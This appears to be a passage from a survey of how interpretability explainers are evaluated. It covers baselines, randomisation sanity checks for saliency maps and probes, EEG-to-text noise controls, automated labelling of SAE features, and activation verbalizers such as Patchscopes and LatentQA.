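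A baseline can also be weak because nobody trained it for the task. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a text-only model multiple-choice questions from two image benchmarks. It gave the right answer an average probability of 25.5% on VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar, close to chance. They then trained it on the questions and answers in four fifths of each test set and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every question. That average rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, but only to 29.5% on MMStar. The first test had missed regularities that a model could learn. An explainer may learn such regularities in training, so a fair baseline needs the same training without the vectors.

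### Questions about images, without the images

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading vision-language models from 2025 on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This shows that the benchmarks are a poor test of vision and that the models can often answer correctly without images. It does not show that the models ignore the images they receive, and the researchers do not claim this.

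The baseline also depended on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given the same question without comment. A researcher who used only the prompt that asked for a guess would have underestimated how much the model could answer from text. Averages can also mislead, because access to the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

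Researchers found partial dependence when they changed the image instead of removing it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on questions such as whether a photo contains a baseball glove. Accuracy fell to near chance without the photo, so the models were using it. But when the researchers replaced the object with something else, six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently drawing much of their evidence from the rest of the scene.

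*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used images that contradict common expectations, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary images and 46.7% on the altered ones, and errors shifted towards what is usually true. The prompts made the task harder by first drawing attention to the usual answer.

### Combining the two tests for an explainer

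For an explainer, the partial-input baseline does the same task without the vector. It may receive only the prompt or, as in later tests of verbalizers, the text that the target model read. The swap test shuffles the vectors between examples. In the table, a baseline is strong if it scores well above chance.

| | Swapping the vector changes the output | Swapping the vector does not change the output |
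|---|---|---|
| **Strong baseline** | The explainer uses the vector, but a good score does not show that the vector helped. | The explainer ignores the vector on these examples, and any success comes from its other inputs or its prior. |
| **Weak baseline** | The explainer uses the vector. If it also scores well, the vector probably supplied the answer, though perhaps only through a coarse cue such as the topic. | The explainer ignores the vector. If it scores well anyway, the baseline was too weak. |

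An explainer whose output never changes with the vector is doing the task without the vector, just as the baseline does, so a well-trained baseline should be able to match its score. If the baseline scores far lower, it may have had less training or a less helpful prompt.

If the output does change, scoring the explanations from swapped vectors against the original answers shows whether the vector contributed to the score. Suppose an explainer is right 80% of the time with its own vectors and the baseline is right 60%. If the explainer still scores 80% with swapped vectors, the changes in its output did not affect its score. If it drops to 60% or below, its lead over the baseline came from the vectors.

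Most explainers will match neither column exactly, as with the MultiNLI models, so the share of outputs that change is more informative than a pass or a fail. An unchanged output counts against an explainer only if the right answer has changed. For example, the output "a sports report" should stay the same when one sports report is swapped for another. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs by hand for each dataset, and left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of its pairs. A test for one fact needs hard negatives, similar to Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises.

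## 2018 to 2024: randomising the model or the input

Partial-input baselines and swap tests change a model's input, whereas researchers working on saliency maps changed the model being explained. A saliency map explains an image classifier's decision by giving every pixel an importance score. The simplest method uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S(x) is the classifier's score for a class. For each pixel, the gradient gives how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

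Other methods modify this gradient. Gradient × input multiplies it by the pixel values. Integrated gradients averages it over a series of images between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM calculates a map of importance at the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

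These methods are formulas rather than trained explainers, but they can fail in a similar way. Because they have access to the image, they can produce a plausible map that depends little on the classifier.

### Two tests: random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that reflects what a classifier has learned should change when the learning is destroyed. Their first test replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original. They did this in three ways:

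- **Full:** every weight becomes random at once.
- **Cascading:** the output layer becomes random first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input.
- **Single-layer:** one layer becomes random while all the others keep their trained weights, which shows which layers the map depends on.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map for a CT scan is the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

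They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of edges.

The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the shuffled-label test, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still marked most of a handwritten digit as important.

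For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. SSIM and the unsigned correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. A blank pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is, so the object's shape remains visible even when the gradients are random.

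Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output, especially those from guided backpropagation. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its outline, even though the map would look much the same for any classifier.

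A very small network shows where the edges come from. Suppose that it slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, a is the same at every position, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. This happens for almost any filter, trained or random. The edges in the map come from the image and the network's design.

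Text inversion is the closest equivalent in a verbalizer, because it too describes the input and not the model.

### Objections to the task, the measure and the randomisation

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome may have been due to the images used. An image from the MNIST dataset contains a single handwritten digit and nothing else. A saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too, so the two networks' maps could match even if the saliency method were perfect.

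They therefore designed tasks for which the right map was known and would differ from a random network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. The plain gradient also passed. The evidence is example images rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

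The original result still holds for the original images. For an ordinary digit, it is hard to tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. Their objection also applies to swap tests in which the right answer stays the same.

A second objection concerns the similarity measure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an almost perfect result under SSIM. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

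(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. A method that ignored the classifier and drew random dots would pass easily. Gradients in deep networks also resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that they did so well.

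Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods on this test. The test has its own weakness, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data.

Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should partly survive cascading randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of activations are given random weights, and one group is at least ten times stronger than the other, the paper's theorem shows that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which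 carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely change the classifier's output, in which case the map should barely change either. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients on images with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high. On a text classifier, the maps changed completely either way. Each word's score is a sum over many coordinates, and the effect of the multiplication largely cancels out in that sum.

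The network can affect the result of a sanity check more than the saliency method does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) rated four methods on three detectors by eye, using 15 detections. All four got the top score on EfficientDet-D0, while guided backpropagation got the lowest on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has none of the units at which guided backpropagation alters the gradient, so on that detector the method is identical to the plain gradient.

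Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise that had favoured gradients. The gradient methods did worse under it. The other version drops pairwise similarity and measures how much more disordered a map becomes once all the weights are random:

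(ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before),

where ξ is the entropy of the map's values. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the order from 2018. But it has a blind spot of its own, because a map that moved from one object to another without becoming more disordered would score zero. In some settings, it also ranked established methods such as GradCAM slightly below a map of random numbers.

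Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested gave explanations that changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so all of them passed the yes/no test. An explanation that stays the same when the target model changes in a way that should matter does not describe what changed, but a change alone is only weak evidence in an explanation's favour, because an explanation made of random dots would change too. A verbalizer's explanation must also change by more than it does between two runs on the same vector.

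### Control tasks for trained readers

Probes, unlike saliency methods, are trained. They are classifiers that learn to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. When a probe succeeds, the activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on meaningless labels as well as real ones. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising the word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

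They used activations from the language model ELMo and compared a linear probe to small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes were almost equally accurate. But the large one learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

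Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called the choice between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that learns the task a "false dichotomy". If the question is how much information an activation R contains about a tag T, any probe gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average loss. The best probe gives the tightest bound, so there is no reason to prefer a weak one. They proposed weakening the input instead, by asking how much the activation adds to the identity of the word alone. For parts of speech, activations from the language model BERT gave a higher estimate than word identity in only five of eleven languages.

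Mutual information measures the information in the vector, however hard it is to extract, whereas selectivity indicates how much of the probe's accuracy could come from memorising. Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights.

The concern is greater for verbalizers, which have far more capacity than these probes. Suppose a verbalizer learns to report the profession of the person a text mentions. It might read the profession from the activation, or it might read only the name and recall the matching profession. A control task would train a second verbalizer to report a profession assigned at random to each name. If the second verbalizer did equally well, the first one's success would show only that the activation contains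 the name.

### Brain recordings compared with noise

The closest early parallel to a verbalizer is a decoder that turns brain signals into text. Both give a fluent language model numbers that no person can read. Several of these decoders appeared to produce sentences from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked a widely used design on EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An encoder received 840 numbers for each word, measured while the reader looked at that word, and passed its output to BART, a pretrained text generator. No sentence appeared in both the training and test data. They trained one copy of the model on the recordings and another on random numbers, tested each on both kinds of input, and repeated the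 experiment with two other text generators.

They also scored each model with and without teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | BART, teacher forcing | T5 | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
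| Recordings | Recordings | 13.7 | 39.3 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| Recordings | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 | 15.4 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Recordings | 14.1 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 43.6 |

The design combines the two tests from language inference. Comparing the first two rows shows whether a trained decoder benefits from its input, as in a swap test. Comparing the first row with the last gives a partial-input baseline with the same training. The recordings contributed nothing for BART on either comparison. T5 lost about one point on each of two mixes of texts when noise replaced the recordings, so it may have used them slightly. On the second mix, however, a T5 that had never received a recording scored within half a point of the T5 given recordings.

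Teacher forcing nearly tripled BART's score without using any brain data. As with Bowman and colleagues' decoder, most of the score came from being given the correct previous words. Without those words, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a lukewarm film review, BART wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946".

Equal scores don't prove that the output never changed, but measuring the likelihood gap between matched and mismatched recordings would show whether it did. Noise is also a cruder replacement than a recording from another sentence, because it could lower the scores just by being unfamiliar to the decoders. That isn't a problem here, since noise barely changed the scores.

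The result also doesn't show that EEG contains no language. In 2026, Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same data and again found no significant difference between recordings and noise. They then recorded people silently repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times, and trained the models to match a numerical representation of the sentence instead of its words. Correlations with the right representation were 0.09 to 0.17 for recordings and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. However, every model's noise score is the same on the new data as on the old, to two decimal places. The researchers may have reused the old scores, in which case the new data lack a noise control.

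### What each kind of randomisation tests

These experiments randomise three different things, and each has a counterpart for a verbalizer.

| What becomes random | Counterpart for a verbalizer | What it means if the explanations stay equally good |
|---|---|---|
| The target model's weights | Explain activations from an untrained copy that reads the same text | They do not depend on what the target model learned |
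| The input vector | Replace the activation with noise or with one from another text | They owe their quality to the prompt and the prior |
| The pairing of vectors and labels | Train a second verbalizer on consistent but arbitrary answers | The verbalizer can memorise answers, so its success says little about how the target model represents them |

Adebayo and colleagues' shuffled-label test also breaks a pairing, but it belongs in the first row because it does so while the target model is being trained, which produces a different set of weights to explain. Hewitt and Liang break the pairing while training the reader and leave the target model unchanged.

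An explainer can pass one test and fail another. Guided backpropagation follows the image closely, so swapping images would change its map, yet random weights hardly matter to it on ordinary photographs. The EEG decoders fail at the input. A verbalizer that relies on text inversion would pass a swap of vectors, because a different text gives a different answer. It could still fail when the target's weights become random, since even an untrained network's activations may retain much of the text. (Researchers later used randomly initialised transformers in this way to check automatic feature labels.)

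When the target's weights are randomised, a verbalizer trained on the original network's activations may produce nonsense simply because the new activations are unfamiliar. Saliency maps avoid this problem. A fair comparison needs a second verbalizer, trained from the start on the untrained network's activations.

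## 2023 to 2025: automatic labels for neurons and features

Large language models have too many components for people to describe by hand, so researchers use other language models to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a short label for every neuron in GPT-2, an older model. A neuron is a unit of the network that outputs one number at each token (a word or part of a word).

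Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so later work mostly labels the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in that list is a feature, which usually responds to a narrower range of text than a neuron does.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline with three steps:

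1. The target model processes a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, and the pipeline records how active the feature is at each token.
2. An explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 excerpts in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label.
3. A second model, the scorer, receives the label and other excerpts, and predicts where the feature is active.

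This explainer never receives an activation vector. It works from texts and activation strengths, and its label covers a feature's behaviour across many texts.

Bills and colleagues had the scorer estimate the neuron's activity at every token. Their score is the correlation between those estimates and the real values, so chance is 0. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper alternatives. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, the detection score is

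½ × (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected),

and chance is 0.5. For an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74 with the pipeline's own labels and 0.51 with random ones.

### What the score excludes and what it lets through

Detection catches an explainer that ignores the feature. A label unrelated to the feature fits active and inactive excerpts equally often, so it scores about 0.5. A label that fits every text, such as "words", also scores 0.5, because the scorer accepts every excerpt, whether active or inactive. An explainer that gave every feature the same label would score above chance only on the features the label happened to fit.

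But a label that is much too broad can score almost perfectly. Suppose a feature is active only in texts about chess, which are 1 in 1,000 excerpts, and its label is "games and sports", which fits 1 in 20. The scorer accepts every active excerpt and wrongly accepts about 5% of the inactive ones, for a score of about 0.975. Yet the feature is active in only 2% of the excerpts that fit the label.

Labels that merely correlate with the feature also score well for the same reason. If a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word *bank*" will get a high score because randomly chosen inactive excerpts hardly ever contain the word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking inactive excerpts from similar features as hard negatives.

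The score also measures prediction, not influence on the target model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs and found a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between their label scores and how well their features could steer a model's output.

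### Testing the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for scoring neuron labels. Each metric compares how active the neuron is on each input with whether that input fits the label. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of active inputs that fit the label, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron, is perfect for both "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these, and of the three labels only "pet" gets a perfect score.

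The researchers turned this example into two general tests. They started with neurons whose correct concept they knew or could estimate, and a list of the inputs that fit each concept. The missing labels test removes a random half of that list, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the metric fell by more than 0.001, averaged over eight settings with vision and language models.

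| Metric | Half the list removed | List doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activity | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
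| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% in both columns and in simulations of ideal neurons. Besides the three in the table, only cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed.

Several of the failures matter for automatic labels. The detection score is a form of balanced accuracy, and many papers report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active example ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Bills and colleagues calculated correlations on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activated the neuron.

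Most of these metrics fail because neurons and features are rarely active. Suppose that a concept fits a share p of all inputs and matches the neuron perfectly. Doubling the list adds a false match for p/(1 − p) of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by

p / (2(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001, the change is 0.0005, which is too small to count as a fall. IoU drops from 1 to about 0.5 however rare the concept is. In the simulations, every metric except recall detected the extra inputs when the concept applied to more than 10% of the data.

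A metric that fails a test can still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric ranked correct concepts above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, while balanced accuracy scored 0.80, close to the F1 score's 0.81. Correlation on the mixture of highly active and random inputs scored only 0.66. But using all inputs takes a lot of computation for rare features, because a feature active in 1 of 1,000 excerpts would appear about once in every five random samples of 200.

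*From Input to Output* (2026) avoids this problem by having a language model write test prompts from the label. Some prompts should activate the feature, and others are close in meaning but should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it is low if either rate is low. The label "Games and sports" would score badly for the chess feature, because prompts about football would not activate it. A label naming a single chess opening would fail on the second kind, because prompts about other openings would activate the feature.

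### High scores for random networks

A label can also be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of the saliency randomisation tests to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

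- **Trained:** the normal model.
- **Step 0:** the same model before any training.
- **Re-randomised, with embeddings:** every weight is replaced by Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- **Re-randomised, without embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings.
- **Control:** the trained model, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs.

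For each version, they trained SAEs from scratch on activations from several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. They sampled 100 features per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels, and reported AUCs for fuzzing and detection.

The trained model and its three randomised versions got similar scores in many settings, while the control scored much lower. The same was broadly true of standard measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model's label scores even appeared to fall in the later layers. Results were similar for the two models whose SAEs were also trained on ten times as much text.

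The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activity in its most active excerpts. The entropy is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, but in the randomised ones it tended to stay low. Features of the randomised models generally scored worse the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

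Random networks can have features for single words because they process a given token consistently. Even a random embedding is the same each time "papers" occurs, so the word produces a recognisable pattern in the activations that an SAE can learn to detect. The control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues also give an argument for why random layers can preserve such structure. If an activation is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active but have different directions. Their experiments with small networks suggest that random layers may even make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

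### What the random networks show

The high scores do not mean that the explainer invented its labels. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "papers", and its label correctly named that word and the documents it refers to. But in the re-randomised versions, a feature for "small" got an overly broad label about adjectives of size, and a feature for "Stark" got an incorrect one about people or entities with authority.

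The experiment also does not show that labels stay the same when the weights change. Heap and colleagues compared average scores for different sets of features, each with its own labels, and two SAEs can have the same average score without sharing any labels. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, compared two saliency maps of the same image.

The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, so a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. A feature that responds to one word is easy to predict whether or not the network has learned anything. Its label may be true and specific, yet describe a property of the input text.

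Heap and colleagues recommend comparing SAE results with those from a suitable random network before attributing any feature to learning. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also recommend developing measures of how much computation a feature reflects, and regard their entropy measure as a preliminary example. That measure is limited because a feature that responds to random tokens would also have high entropy, as the control's features did.

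Randomising the SAE instead of the target model gives more mixed results. Paulo and colleagues found that a randomly initialised SAE had a median detection score of only 0.54. However, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. They report a label score of 0.87 for these SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. But one type was not very random, because training could turn each feature's direction until its cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction turned that far can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a newly learned direction, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

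### A score that does not require the label

Researchers still use these scores to compare SAE designs, although other factors can affect them more. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that in two models, the text collection, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the label together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. The design accounted for at most 11% of the variation, for detection scores in one model, where the text collection accounted for 50%.

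*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, December 2026) showed that a simple rule could beat language-model scorers at fuzzing without using the label. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and scores. Its software marks only the strongly active tokens in active excerpts, but in inactive excerpts it marks as many tokens as have any activation, even weak, in an average active excerpt. As a result, across 500 GPT-2 features, inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

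A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to give the rule the number of marks the inactive excerpts carried in each run. A version that used only the marks in the run scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

As with the hypothesis-only baselines for language inference, the existence of a shortcut does not prove that a model uses it. When Chen redistributed the marks so that they revealed nothing, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so that scorer had apparently not been counting marks. Chen also did not find that published rankings of SAEs were wrong.

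Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label and shuffling the labels between features removes that advantage. One commercial scorer met this standard on excerpts cut at random positions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' real activity when given the right labels, and 0.01 when given shuffled ones.

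## 2024 to 2025: verbalizers tested against the input text alone

Verbalizers receive the activation itself, unlike the explainers that label neurons and features. Researchers can overwrite one of a language model's vectors with an activation from another run as the model processes a prompt, and the model will continue as if the activation had been part of its prompt. Three methods based on this idea appeared in 2024.

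### How an activation gets into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, query an activation with an unfinished sentence. To find out what an activation reveals about the United States, for instance, they proceed as follows:

1. The target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the researchers save its activation at the word "States" in one layer.
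2. A second model, usually a copy of the target, receives the prompt "The largest city in x". At a chosen layer, the researchers replace its vector for "x" with the saved activation.
3. The second model completes the sentence. Its answer counts as correct if "New York City" appears within 20 tokens.

The second model, the verbalizer, needs no extra training. Some prompts ask it for a description. For the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", it produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from activations in the first two layers of Vicuna 13B. From the fifth layer, it described the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and from the sixth, it described Diana herself.

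In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) ask the model for a summary instead. Their prompt contains a message of five placeholder words, and the reply already begins with a promise to summarise it. They overwrite all five placeholders with the same activation and let the model write the rest of the reply.

Both methods use an untrained verbalizer, which may handle activations from a middle layer badly because they look different from the vectors a model normally has at an early layer. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first posted in December 2024) therefore trains the verbalizer, using a method called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). In a typical training example, the target model receives the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives the resulting activations and the question "How will the assistant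 speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". The training set has 16,732 examples. LIT takes the layer 15 activations for a whole stretch of text and inserts them at the verbalizer's input.

Pan and colleagues noticed that the verbalizer could take a shortcut by decoding the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction itself. In part of the training, they therefore supplied only the activations for the question about the sky. These still reflect the instruction, because the target's attention layers pass information from earlier words to later ones.

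### What the first results left open

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes on twelve sets of facts, using the model GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six. For the currencies of countries, it scored 51% and the probe 18%. But the scoring favored Patchscopes, which produced one answer for each layer where the researchers could insert the activation and needed only one to be correct, while the probe had one attempt.

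The researchers also kept only facts that GPT-J could complete from a written prompt, so GPT-J would score 100% when given that prompt. The test could show that an activation still identifies its subject, but not that Patchscopes finds anything beyond the text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation does not contain. For example, if the activation identifies the United States, the verbalizer can supply New York City from its own knowledge.

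SelfIE's main test used text-based games. The verbalizer received the activation of an object and chose between two possible states for it. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples, and Chen and colleagues concluded that its interpretations were faithful. They describe this result as recovering 60% to 80% of the information, but guessing would be right half the time. If the two states are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally common, 60% accuracy conveys only 0.03 bits of the one bit available, and 80% accuracy conveys 0.28 bits.

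Chen and colleagues also saw that a verbalizer might take "Mount Everest" from the activation and then add "is a popular tourist attraction" by itself. To tell the two apart, they gave each word the score

P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words).

This is an early word-by-word test of dependence, similar to the likelihood gap for latent codes. But it compares against an unfilled placeholder, not another activation, so a word that suits any activation about mountains can still score well. Subtracting probabilities instead of their logarithms also hides large differences. A word that rises from 0.1% to 10% scores about the same as one that rises from 90% to 99%, although the first gains 6.6 bits of log-probability and the second 0.14.

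Pan and colleagues report that LIT scored highest, averaging 70% on six of the twelve sets of facts, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. But they took the probe figures from the Patchscopes paper, where the target model was GPT-J, while LIT explained Llama 3.

Pan and colleagues compared LIT with GPT-4, which was given only text. They told the target model to pretend to be a famous person, such as Claude Shannon, and LIT had to identify the person from the model's activations on the user's messages. GPT-4 was given the whole conversation except for the instruction. LIT beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on a list of scientists and by 2.7 on an easier list. But only the target model was given the instruction, so a verbalizer that merely recovered the words "Claude Shannon" from its activations would have had the same advantage over GPT-4.

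They argue that LIT could not score so well if it were hallucinating. They also used LIT to steer the target, by calculating how the activations would have to change for LIT to give a different answer. If LIT ignored the activations, changing them would not affect its answer and the steering would fail, so the success of the steering is good evidence that LIT depends on them. Neither argument addresses whether LIT's answers contain any information beyond what is in the input text.

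### The same questions, answered from the text

In September 2025, Li and colleagues asked whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information that black-box access cannot provide. They ran LIT and Patchscopes on the six sets of facts that Pan and colleagues had used, then gave the same model the original text and the question without any activations. If the tasks required privileged information, this text-only baseline should have done worse than the verbalizers.

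The table gives the share of correct answers when Llama 3.1 8B was both target and verbalizer. The scores for LIT and Patchscopes are averages over activations from the first 15 layers.

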